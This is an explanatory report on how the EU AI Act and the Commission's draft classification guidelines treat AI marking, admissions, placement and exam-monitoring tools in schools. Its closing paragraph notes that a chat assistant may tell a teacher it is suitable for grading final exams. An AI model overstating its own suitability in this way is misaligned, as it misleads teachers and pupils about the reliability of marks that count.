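# Regulating general-purpose AI models used for high-risk decisions in education

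## Models, products and schools: the background

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Schools (here including universities and vocational colleges) now use such products to mark essays, sort applications, place students and monitor exams, although nobody trained the underlying models specifically for those jobs. The European Union's main law on the subject, the AI Act of 2024, classifies AI systems for certain uses in education as "high-risk" and allows them only under strict requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set 2 December 2027 as the date when these requirements start to apply. Until then, the rules that apply when a school marks with AI are more limited: some outright bans, transparency duties, duties on the companies that train models,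 and ordinary data protection law.

### From the model to the classroom

A model developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral, trains a model on a very large body of text and then trains it further to follow instructions. A school that wants a marking product will often deal with a vendor, a company that builds the product on someone else's model. The vendor usually has no copy of that model. Its software sends text to the developer's servers and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and a vendor can then run the model on its own machines.

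An unadapted model might respond to a pupil's essay with praise, a summary or a rewritten version. To make it give marks, the vendor writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, such as "mark out of 20, apply these five criteria, and add two sentences of comment". The vendor's software places these instructions ahead of every request, and the teacher normally does not see them. The vendor can also supply documents, such as an exam board's marking scheme or sample answers, and the software adds the relevant passages to the request. Instructions and documents do not change the model itself. The vendor can change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller collection of examples, such as 5,000 essays with the marks teachers gave them. This training alters the model's parameters, and the fine-tuned model can behave in ways its original developer never tested.

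Suppose a state secondary school in the EU buys an essay-marking tool from a vendor that built it on a developer's model. A teacher uploads a class's essays, and the tool sends each one to the model with the vendor's instructions and the school's marking scheme. The teacher then sees a proposed mark with comments. Another teacher, who has no login for the tool, pastes essays into an ordinary chat assistant, asks it to mark them out of 20, and copies the results into the grade book. Both sets of marks count towards the pupils' final grades, and the same model may have produced both.

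German schools can already buy products much like the vendor's tool. *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (Mühlhoff, 2026) defends two studies of three such products, fobizz, FelloFish and Edaira, in which researchers submitted the same ten texts repeatedly under unchanged criteria. The widest spread of scores for a single text was 24 percentage points on FelloFish and 35 on Edaira. The FelloFish total is the researchers' own average of the tool's scores for each criterion; the product does not issue a school grade. Critics objected that the studies included no human markers for comparison, and teachers do disagree with one another. Mühlhoff replies that the studies asked only whether a tool repeats its own judgement. That is a fair reply, but the researchers constructed the ten texts to expose faults, so the results show that such swings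 happen but not how often real pupils would face them.

### How many teachers and colleges do this

Only a minority of teachers still use AI for marking. Kenney, in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers in which eight in ten used AI for their work and 8% of those users marked or graded with it. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that 62% of US teachers had used AI for work and that 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback. These figures amount to roughly 6% of all teachers in the UK survey and 9% in the US one. The US figure probably overstates the use of AI for marking, since it includes comments given without a grade.

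The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Deutsches Schulbarometer 2026* found that 52% of German teachers use AI several times a month, up from 32% a year earlier. They use it mainly to write exercises and plan lessons.

It is also not unusual for teachers to use a chat assistant that their school did not provide. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of teachers had used AI but only 44% said that their school provides AI software for them, so at least 18% had used AI without reporting that their school provides it. Only 23% knew of a formal school policy on teachers' use. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports from a Gallup study of 2,069 US public school teachers that 58% receive no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback.

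AI use is lower still in admissions, at least for reading what applicants write. For *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to about 2,800 US institutions in July 2025. Of the 345 that answered, fewer than 5% used AI to review written application materials, while 16% were considering scoring them automatically. These figures are rough because only about one in eight institutions responded, and they describe the admissions round before last.

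### Why general-purpose models fit the Act badly

The AI Act takes the approach of product safety law, in which the duties attached to a product depend on what it is for. The Act calls this the "intended purpose" and defines it as the use that the provider intends, as it appears in the instructions for use, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation (definition reproduced from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The vendor's essay tool is easy to classify as high-risk, because the vendor advertises it on its website for marking pupils' essays, and evaluating learning outcomes is one of the four educational uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

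A general-purpose model has no purpose of this kind. The Act defines it as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The model used in the essay tool may also be used in a recipe app and a travel agent's help desk. An ordinary chat assistant is similar. It is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a finished product that can serve many purposes. In the example, the purpose of marking comes only from the teacher's request, typed long after the company put the assistant on the market. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must take such misuse into account, but it does not by itself make a system high-risk.

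Starting from purpose makes sense because if the ability to mark an essay made a system high-risk, every capable chat assistant would be high-risk, and the company behind the recipe app would have to meet requirements written for exams. The drawback is that a product's legal status depends heavily on the company's own description of it, which can be vague.

The developer, the vendor and the school each have only part of the knowledge needed to judge whether the marks are accurate and fair. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but has never seen the school's marking scheme. The vendor knows the scheme and the instructions but may know almost nothing about the training data. The school knows its pupils, including which ones are writing in a second language, but knows little about the developer's or vendor's work.

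When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses and set no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still considering the proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the Council then made several changes to the proposal, including a new chapter on general-purpose models. The final text appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

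The resulting law regulates systems according to the risks of their use, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A developer must fulfil the duties in the model chapter regardless of how customers use its model. The high-risk requirements apply to the finished system, so in the example they fall first on the vendor.

### What providers and deployers owe

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The vendor is the provider of the essay tool. The Act also calls whoever supplies a general-purpose model a provider, so the developer is the provider of the model. According to Limante's slides for the Commission's AI Office, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, the provider of a high-risk system must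 manage risks and data quality, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it must show that the system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment, then sign a declaration and affix the CE mark, which also appears on toys and appliances. It must also keep documentation, register the system in an EU database and continue monitoring it after sale.

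A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The school is the deployer of the essay tool. It must use a high-risk system correctly, assign trained people to oversee it, ensure that the input data is representative where it controls the input, and keep logs. It may also have to inform the pupils concerned. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the system, and public bodies must register their use. These duties are lighter than the vendor's, but a school of 1,000 pupils is unlikely to have a compliance department to carry them out. It is less clear who deploys the chat assistant. Marking is professional work, so the exception for personal use does not cover the teacher, but it is arguable whether a teacher who acts without the school's knowledge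 uses the assistant under the school's authority.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules for education were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline. The European Union said the postponement was needed because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. Without these, companies would have had to prove compliance before the method for doing so was settled.

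| Date | What applies | Meaning for the example school |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibited practices; AI literacy | No software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, with narrow medical and safety exceptions; the school must support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | The developer owes documentation and information about its model |
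| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining rules | A chatbot that talks to pupils must make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems sold before August 2026 | Older chat assistants must now mark the text they generate |
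| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, education included | The vendor's and the school's main duties begin |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Little direct effect |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | An essay tool already on the market before December 2027 must comply |

The rules that apply today affect essay marking only marginally. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in education among nine banned practices, but the ban concerns inferences from biometric data, and an essay tool that reads typed text collects none. The transparency duty protects people who interact directly with an AI system. A pupil whose teacher runs an essay through a tool has not done so, so this duty does not require that the pupil be told. The AI literacy duty does apply to schools,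 but in a softened form since July 2026. Schools and companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

No essay tool is a high-risk system yet, because the postponement covers the classification rules as well as the duties. The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, but a system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A vendor who makes a first sale in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the unchanged product to private schools indefinitely. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The law firm Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for public-authority systems in general, but the date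 appears in a provision on systems already on the market, so it more likely applies only to those. A state school that buys a newly launched tool in 2028 should expect the full rules to apply immediately.

The requirement that a product stay "unchanged" is hard to apply when the product is built on someone else's model. Developers often replace their models and retire old ones, so a vendor may have to move its tool to a new model, which may mark the same essay differently. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it mentions replacing an underlying model, so a vendor who relies on the grace period cannot be sure that it will still apply after the developer's next release.

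## Which educational uses are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 3 of that annex deals with education. In the wording that Limante reproduces, it covers AI systems intended to be used:

- (a) to determine access or admission to educational and vocational training institutions, or to assign people to them;
- (b) to evaluate learning outcomes, also where schools use the results "to steer the learning process";
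- (c) to assess the appropriate level of education that a person will receive or be able to access;
- (d) to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour of students during tests.

The list is exhaustive, so a tool that writes exercises or draws up the timetable is not high-risk under point 3, however much a school relies on it. These four entries become binding law on 2 December 2027, but their exact reach is not fully settled. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed reading and explains the entries with examples. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's reading.

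The Commission does not seem to have adopted the final classification guidelines yet. Its consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and a week later the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, does not list their adoption. Vendors designing products for 2027 therefore have to work from a text that could still change.

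### What the four entries cover

The European Commission reads "educational and vocational training institutions" broadly, to include public and private institutions, online and in person, from early childhood to adult education. Tools for training teachers fall outside point 3, though they may come under the Act's separate entries on employment. A chat assistant that a student uses to practise French at home, without the school requiring it, also falls outside point 3, unless the system leads to a credential that public authorities recognise. National control over education policy does not affect the classification, so a grading tool has the same status in Finland as in Portugal.

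Admission under (a) covers schools and apprenticeships as well as universities. A system that reviews applications, transcripts and test scores to determine who is eligible is high-risk, and so is software that a municipality uses to assign pupils to schools or an employment agency uses to match people with apprenticeships. The Commission also includes automated checks of who qualifies for a scholarship. That stretches the text a little, since a scholarship is money and not a place, but a student who cannot pay the fees without one may lose their place. A website that suggests degree programmes to secondary pupils based on their interests is not high-risk, because the pupils decide where to apply.

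In the Commission's view, (b) covers only summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or counts towards one. Formative evaluation is continuing feedback meant to improve learning. It falls outside (b) because it does not count towards a grade or qualification and so, in the Commission's view, does not significantly influence a pupil's educational path. Summative evaluation includes intermediate grades that feed into a final one, so a weekly quiz worth 2% of the year's mark is summative, as are most marks in a school that relies on continuous assessment.

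Entry (c) covers systems that assess what level of education is appropriate for someone, whether they are already in a course of study or about to start one. One example is a tool that recommends to staff whether a new student belongs in the beginner, intermediate or advanced class. Another is a system that recommends placements for pupils with special educational needs based on IQ tests, teachers' comments, psychological reports and medical history. The Commission excludes systems that suggest suitable levels to the students themselves, based on the interests and career goals they have typed in, as long as no institution uses the system to place them.

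Point (d) covers systems that both monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during a controlled test that counts towards a grade. A typical example is exam software that combines facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring. The exam can take place in a hall or at home, and the software can analyse the student's behaviour live or afterwards. Cameras used to detect bullying in the school cafeteria are outside (d), though they may be high-risk under the Act's biometric entries if they identify people at a distance.

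### The filter and the profiling exception

A system with a listed purpose can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3). This provision, which the Commission calls the filter, is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider applies it to its own product and needs to meet only one of four conditions. The European Commission gives educational examples for each:

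1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the level of study applied for, or working out a weighted average of grades that a teacher has already given. Scoring or ranking applicants is not a narrow procedural task.
2. The system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. A tool may check an exam paper that a teacher has written for ambiguous wording. It may not produce a materially different result.
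3. The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and a person properly reviews what it finds. One example is a tool that flags a teacher who has always marked a certain assignment generously and suddenly gives one group low marks for the same work.
4. The system performs a preparatory task, such as translating and indexing application documents, or drawing up questions with which a teacher can assess whether a student is ready for a course. A specific recommendation about the student is no longer preparatory.

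The filter's conditions are narrower than they may look. There is no separate test of whether a product is harmless in practice, so a vendor cannot rely on a good safety record. The Commission insists on a narrow reading because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke also warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasons before the product goes on the market and register the product in the EU database.

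Even a system that meets one of the conditions remains high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so whether a system profiles people depends on whether it uses personal data to evaluate them. A tool that sorts files by the degree named on the form handles personal data but does not evaluate anyone. If it also predicts which applicants will drop out, it profiles them and remains high-risk.

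Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. It only prevents a system that already has a listed purpose from using the filter. A learning analytics platform that tracks each pupil's engagement may well profile pupils, but the Commission places such platforms outside (b) because it treats them as support for learning, so neither the filter nor its exception applies.

### Human review and split systems

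When the European Commission decides whether a system has a listed purpose, it gives no weight to the common vendor claim that the teacher always makes the final decision. It considers what the system is for, and a tool that proposes grades is for evaluating learning outcomes whether or not a teacher confirms the grades. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If oversight also removed high-risk status, any system that met this requirement would be exempt from all the others.

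Human involvement can affect how the filter applies, but only as evidence of what the system does. If a teacher writes the exam alone and the tool then corrects its grammar, the teacher's role helps to show that the tool merely improves completed work. Adding a "confirm" button to a grading tool does not show that the tool's role is similarly limited. Similarly, the Commission counts placement systems as high-risk even though staff may override the recommended course level, because a poorly designed system could misclassify students and harm their opportunities.

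A vendor might also try to claim exemptions by dividing its product into parts. For example, an essay tool might have one module that finds the passages relevant to each marking criterion, a second that compares them with sample answers, and a third that adds up points. The vendor could describe the first as preparatory and the third as procedural. Under the draft, if the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, they count as one system and none keeps its own exemption. The Commission applies the same rule to AI agents that carry out a task through linked actions. A truly separate function, such as a tool that only converts scanned applications into text, can keep its exemption as long as it does not shape the assessment of a particular case.

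This rule matters for products built on language models because vendors commonly build them as chains of requests, in which the answer to one request becomes part of the next. A chain may produce a grade even if each request in it looks trivial.

### Six tasks for a language model

One model can perform all six tasks in the table. The results assume that the provider offers its system for the task described, because whether an all-purpose chat assistant is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider has given it.

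| Task | Listed use | Filter | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on an essay, with no mark that counts | None; formative | Not needed | Not high-risk |
| End-of-unit reports that inform grades | (b) | Does not apply | High-risk |
| Proposing marks that count | (b) | Does not apply | High-risk |
| Recommending a course level to staff | (c) | Does not apply | High-risk |
| Answering general questions about admission | None | Not needed | Not high-risk |
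| Checking homework for AI-written text | Probably none | Not needed | Probably not high-risk |

Essay feedback is the easiest of the six uses to classify. A tool that tells a pupil that the second paragraph lacks evidence, and leaves the marking to the teacher, supports learning. It becomes high-risk once the teacher uses its output to decide the grade. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page of examples for companies and schools, describes a learning assistant that reports each pupil's grades, strengths and weaknesses after every unit. Most of the assistant's work is formative, but the Commission counts it as high-risk because teachers use the reports when they decide grades at the end of the period.

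That example is awkward for vendors because it depends on what teachers do with a report, while the Act classifies systems by what the provider intends. If a vendor consistently describes the same reports as "for feedback only" in its instructions and sales material, the system probably stays outside (b), even though some teachers will use the reports for grades.

A system that proposes a grade is high-risk even if it does not set the grade. Using the tool as a second marker does not easily avoid this classification. If a teacher gives an essay 11 out of 20 and the tool assesses it afresh and suggests 14, the second condition of the filter does not apply, because 14 is a materially different result. The third condition allows a comparison with earlier marking, but not a new assessment based on criteria inferred from that marking. In any case, a tool that judges a pupil's performance from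 the pupil's own work is very likely to be profiling.

The result is much the same for placement. If a language model reads a newcomer's writing sample and advises the school to choose the intermediate class, it is making a specific recommendation about a person, so the task is not preparatory. The school could instead use the same model to suggest interview questions based on the newcomer's record and have a teacher judge the answers. The Commission exempts tools of that kind.

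An admissions chatbot is not high-risk as long as it only provides general information about requirements, deadlines and programmes. However, a chatbot built on a language model may also answer questions about an individual's eligibility. If an applicant describes a foreign diploma and asks whether it is good enough, and the chatbot says no, the applicant may never apply, even though the university has made no decision. The European Commission excludes from the high-risk category chatbots that make neither admission decisions nor personalised recommendations that could influence them, but it gives no example of a chatbot that discourages an applicant. A university that wants to remain clearly outside (a) should have its chatbot refer questions about individual eligibility to staff.

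The Commission exempts file-handling tools that extract "relevant information" from CVs, cover letters and transcripts into a structured format. With fixed fields, such as date of birth or final grade, this is clerical work. But a language model that summarises a cover letter in five lines also selects what the admissions committee will read, and the Commission says elsewhere that labelling material "useful" or "less useful" is not a narrow procedural task. By that standard, a free-form summary of an application is hard to exempt if the committee relies on it.

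### Tutoring that steers learning

The wording of (b) does not distinguish between summative and formative evaluation. Its phrase about outcomes "used to steer the learning process" seems to describe adaptive tutoring well. An adaptive tutor evaluates a pupil's answers and then decides what the pupil will work on next.

The European Commission nevertheless says that adaptive learning systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials should not count as high-risk. Its list of the four entries at the start of its chapter on education omits the phrase about steering. But three paragraphs before it exempts tutoring, it names "automatically steering or personalising" a pupil's further instruction as one use of an evaluation of learning outcomes, giving remedial modules and adaptive resources as examples. A reader could take the same product to be high-risk under the earlier passage and exempt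 under the later one.

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. The first is that the Act regulates educational systems because they can determine the course of a person's education and working life, and tutoring systems generally make no final decisions of that sort. The second is that the words "evaluate learning outcomes" point to summative assessment. The steering phrase can fit this reading, because a summative result can also steer learning, for example when a school moves a pupil to a remedial class after a poor end-of-term mark.

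This reading makes the phrase almost redundant. If the end-of-term mark counts, the system that produced it is already high-risk, whether or not the mark is used for steering. The phrase adds something only if it covers at least some evaluations that steer a pupil without producing a grade, and courts are usually reluctant to treat part of a law as surplus. But a fully literal reading would make a vocabulary app high-risk because it offers a harder word after a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with a list meant for significant risks.

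A position between the two would be more sensible, with the classification depending on how far the steering limits a pupil's later choices. For example, a school might require all its 11-year-olds to use a mathematics platform that gives no grades but keeps some of them on easier material for a whole year. If those pupils have not covered what the advanced class requires by the summer, the platform has had much the same effect as a placement test. Entry (c) may cover such a platform, since the Commission's explanation of (c) includes systems that determine the most suitable "training module" for a student to follow next. A vendor would be unwise to rely only on the exemption for tutoring.

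### Exempted examples that seem to profile

The European Commission's treatment of profiling is the least consistent part of the chapter. The Commission writes that educational systems on the list will often profile people, and that those that do should always be high-risk. If so, the filter should exempt few educational systems, mostly tools that deal with documents. But several of the Commission's examples of exempt systems deal with individual students.

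The clearest case is a tool for online exams. A human invigilator suspects a student who keeps looking away from the screen, and asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this as an improvement of completed human work. But a suspicion is the start of an inquiry, so there is no completed work to improve. The report also evaluates one person's behaviour using that person's data, which fits the Commission's own account of profiling. The exemption looks like a mistake, and exam software companies should not rely on it.

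Software that assigns pupils to schools uses home addresses, catchment areas, siblings' schools and the number of free places. The Commission says that this is profiling, so the filter cannot apply. But it also says that classifying people by characteristics such as age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction or judgement about the person. Measuring the distance from a child's home to a school involves less judgement of the child than deciding that a student types like someone who is cheating.

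The tool that checks teachers' marking patterns has a stronger claim to the exemption, since a recital of the Act gives it as an example. But vendors could easily lose that exemption. In the Commission's chapter on the filter, a tool that looks for deviations in past recruitment decisions is not exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A marking checker that reports that eight essays received unusually low marks is probably exempt, but one that rates each teacher as strict, lenient or unreliable probably profiles the teachers, and may also fall under the employment entry on monitoring workers' performance.

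Problems of this kind were visible before the draft. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, focused on education in its response to the Commission's first consultation on high-risk classification. That response, *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), aims to identify undefined terms and contradictions in the Act, including in how its provisions interact with data protection law, from which the Act takes its definition of profiling.

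### Homework checks and misconduct

Many schools now run homework through software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote it. The European Commission's chapter does not mention these detectors by name, but it places software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database outside (d). The Commission reasons that pupils do homework unsupervised, that the check comes after they hand it in, and that nobody monitors their behaviour while they work. All of this is also true when schools check homework for AI-written text, so the same reasoning should apply.

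This follows the law closely, as (d) refers to behaviour "during tests", but the result is odd given the consequences. A tool that proposes a mark of 12 instead of 13 for a piece of coursework is high-risk, while one that leads the school to accuse the pupil of cheating on the same coursework is not. Yet detectors can be wrong, and a misconduct finding can mean a mark of zero or exclusion from a course.

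Detectors are hard to bring under (b), because the Commission defines the evaluation of learning outcomes as appraising knowledge and skills against a standard, and a detector does not measure how well a pupil has learned anything. The argument for including them is by analogy with the end-of-unit reports. If a report counts because teachers use it to decide grades, then arguably so should a score that leads a teacher to award zero. The argument is stronger for a product that also marks work and lowers its proposed mark when it suspects a chatbot. Because that product proposes marks, it is high-risk as a whole.

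Using a detector on answers that students typed in a supervised exam is different, because the suspected behaviour took place during a test and the Commission includes monitoring that happens afterwards. It is less clear whether scanning the finished text alone counts as "monitoring" the student. If a vendor advertises its detector for both homework and exams, the exam use will probably determine whether the detector is high-risk.

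### Responses to the draft

The Commission's draft took account of a first consultation in June and July 2025 and of comments from member states, according to the consultation form published by BSA, a software industry association. The second consultation drew criticism from more than one side.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, wants clearer interpretations of key provisions. It warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application of the Act, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The exam and school assignment examples could do this because authorities relying on one would reach a different view of profiling than those relying on the other.

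Organisations that run assessments are more worried about rules that reach too far. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association asks the Commission to draw on operational evidence from bodies that already deliver digital assessment on a large scale, so that regulation stays proportionate. This request is reasonable for the filter, because a few facts about how examiners use a tool could settle whether it influences their marks. Such evidence has less bearing on the listed uses, because Parliament and the Council put evaluating learning outcomes on the list and guidelines cannot remove it.

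Teachers' unions, universities and children's rights groups seem to have taken little part in the published debate on the 2026 draft. The European teachers' union federation, however, adopted a position on the original proposal less than seven weeks after the Commission presented it (ETUCE, 2021). The groups' relative silence now is unfortunate because the open questions about tutoring and homework checks concern pupils and teachers at least as much as vendors.

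### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 of the Act already bans systems that infer emotions in education, so the list and the filter are irrelevant to them. The ban applies to companies that sell a system for this purpose and to schools that use one. A system covered by the medical or safety exception is lawful under the Act but will be high-risk from December 2027, normally under the separate biometric entry on emotion recognition.

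The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or way of behaving. The European Commission counts facial expressions, posture, movements and the way a person types as biometric, but not the content of typed text. The ban therefore covers a voice tutor that detects frustration in a pupil's speech and slows down, but not a text tutor that infers frustration because the pupil has written "I give up".

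Exam monitoring comes close to this line. Limante explains that the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, and that both terms have a broad meaning under the ban. The Commission nevertheless treats exam software that uses facial recognition and keystroke analysis as high-risk rather than prohibited. The difference is probably between recording what a student does and inferring what the student feels or plans. Software may report that a second person entered the room or that a student opened a forbidden website. If it reports that a student's face shows nervousness, or that eye movements reveal an intention to cheat, the school may be breaking the law.

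## When a general-purpose assistant is itself high-risk

A company that sells a marking tool has to say what the tool is for, but a teacher can also mark essays with a chat assistant sold only as help with writing, research and everyday work. From 2 December 2027, the assistant's legal status will depend on whether marking is part of its intended purpose. The European Commission proposes an answer in paragraph 12 of the general principles in its draft classification guidelines, and several business associations want that paragraph changed.

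### What counts as the intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the intended purpose solely by the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The definition includes "the specific context and conditions of use" but not customers' behaviour or the product's capabilities. In paragraph 11 of the draft, the European Commission asks providers to describe the intended use unambiguously, including each context if they intend the system for several.

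The definition of intended purpose includes sales material, so a provider cannot describe one purpose in its technical file and advertise another. If a provider describes a product as a writing aid in the manual but advertises on its website that it can mark a whole class's work, marking is part of the intended purpose. A salesperson's promise to a head teacher could also count, since the definition includes "statements", although it would be harder to prove.

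The same function can be high-risk in one context and not in another. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a system that grades students' progress, which is high-risk at a university but not in a language app that leads to no accreditation. An assistant's provider therefore needs to document where and for whom the assistant is meant to work, as well as what it does.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside an assistant's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells an assistant for commenting on drafts, and tells teachers in the manual, the contract and the website not to use it for marks that count. Some teachers will predictably turn the comments into marks anyway, which is still misuse. A teacher's request to mark an essay out of 20 can therefore be an intended use of one assistant and a misuse of another, even if both run on the same model.

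### Paragraph 12, step by step

The European Commission starts with how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. The Act's own list does not name contracts, terms of service or usage policies, though published terms probably count as the "statements" it does name.

If this material presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

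The Commission considers excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service insufficient to keep a general-purpose assistant from being high-risk if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes those uses. Providers must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials.

Any capable language model can mark student work, and this use is easy to foresee because some teachers already use chat assistants for it. An ordinary chat assistant whose provider says nothing about marking would therefore be high-risk under the draft.

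DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the guidelines as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Providers can avoid it only by clearly excluding those purposes in all relevant documents. The law firm names Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT among the multi-purpose tools that organisations regularly ask about. It adds that many providers explicitly advertise such products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A company that does so might not avoid high-risk classification by adding an exception to its terms.

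The exclusion also has to cover uses outside education, because one listed use in any area of Annex III is enough to make a system high-risk. A provider might rule out marking and admissions for its school assistant but advertise that the assistant can rank applicants for teaching posts. The assistant would then be high-risk under the employment entry, even for a head teacher who bought it for lesson planning.

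### Assistants sold to schools

The law firms' commentaries discuss chat assistants in general and do not compare any developer's usage policy with its advertising to schools, so whether a particular company's education edition is high-risk remains an open question. The answer depends on the documents for the edition the school buys, which the company can rewrite at any time. The table applies paragraph 12 to invented combinations of terms and advertising.

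| Terms and usage policy | Education website, examples and templates | Probable status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on high-risk uses | "Helps with any task" | High-risk |
| Silent on high-risk uses | "Marks a class set against your rubric" | High-risk |
| Exclude marking | "Marks a class set against your rubric" | High-risk |
| Exclude "high-risk uses" without explaining them | Lesson planning and "assessment support" | Uncertain, probably high-risk |
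| Exclude marking, admissions, placement, exam monitoring and the other listed uses by name | Lesson planning and comments on drafts, with the same limits stated | Not high-risk |

The fourth combination is likely to be common, because a single sentence that refers to the AI Act is the easiest exclusion to write, though not a very concrete one. A teacher who reads that "high-risk uses under Annex III" are off limits will not know that this includes a weekly quiz worth 2% of the year's mark. The phrase "assessment support" adds to the confusion, since it could mean writing test questions or marking the answers.

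#### An assistant that advertises marking by rubric

Suppose a company sells an education edition of its chat assistant. A video on its page for teachers shows someone uploading a rubric (a table of criteria with a description of each level) and 28 essays. A column of marks then appears, ready for the grade book. The company's terms forbid customers from using the service for any purpose the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

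The film shows the assistant proposing marks that count towards students' results. This use is listed as high-risk, and the Article 6(3) filter does not exempt it. The clause in the terms that forbids this use does not change that, because the film promotes the same use.

The assistant would be high-risk even if the Commission deleted paragraph 12, because the Act itself names sales material as evidence of purpose. The company could change this result by changing the product's role. If the assistant used the rubric only to organise comments on a first draft, and the company said so consistently, this use would count as formative evaluation under the draft guidelines and fall outside the list. A score on a draft is harder to classify. If the website shows "3 out of 4 for structure" without saying whether the score counts towards a grade, an authority that follows paragraph 12 would probably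 assume that it can.

It is less clear how much of the company's business would become high-risk. Paragraph 12 refers to "the system" and does not explain when two editions of one assistant are separate systems. A cautious company would sell marking as a separate product, with its own instructions and technical documentation, and remove it from the general edition. Changing only the name and price would be a weak basis for claiming the editions are separate systems.

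#### An assistant that excludes marking everywhere

A second invented company sells an assistant for planning lessons. Its terms plainly prohibit schools from using it to propose or decide marks that count, to select or place students, to monitor tests, or for any of the other listed uses. The contract, the administrator's guide and the help page for teachers repeat these limits. The website shows lesson plans, practice questions and comments on drafts, and the library of ready-made prompts contains nothing for grading.

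The planning assistant should not be high-risk under paragraph 12, although its underlying model will still produce a mark if a teacher insists. The European Commission asks providers to describe their systems' limits, but does not ask them to make every excluded use technically impossible. A warning when a teacher requests a final grade would strengthen the company's position, while a post on its blog with ten prompts for faster grading would weaken it, even if the marketing department wrote the post without legal review.

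Unlike with ordinary software, a teacher can ask a chat assistant whether it is suitable for grading final exams, and it may answer yes. It is unclear whether this answer is a "statement" by the provider, and the general principles in the draft do not address the question. A provider would be wise to test what its assistant tells teachers about its own uses.

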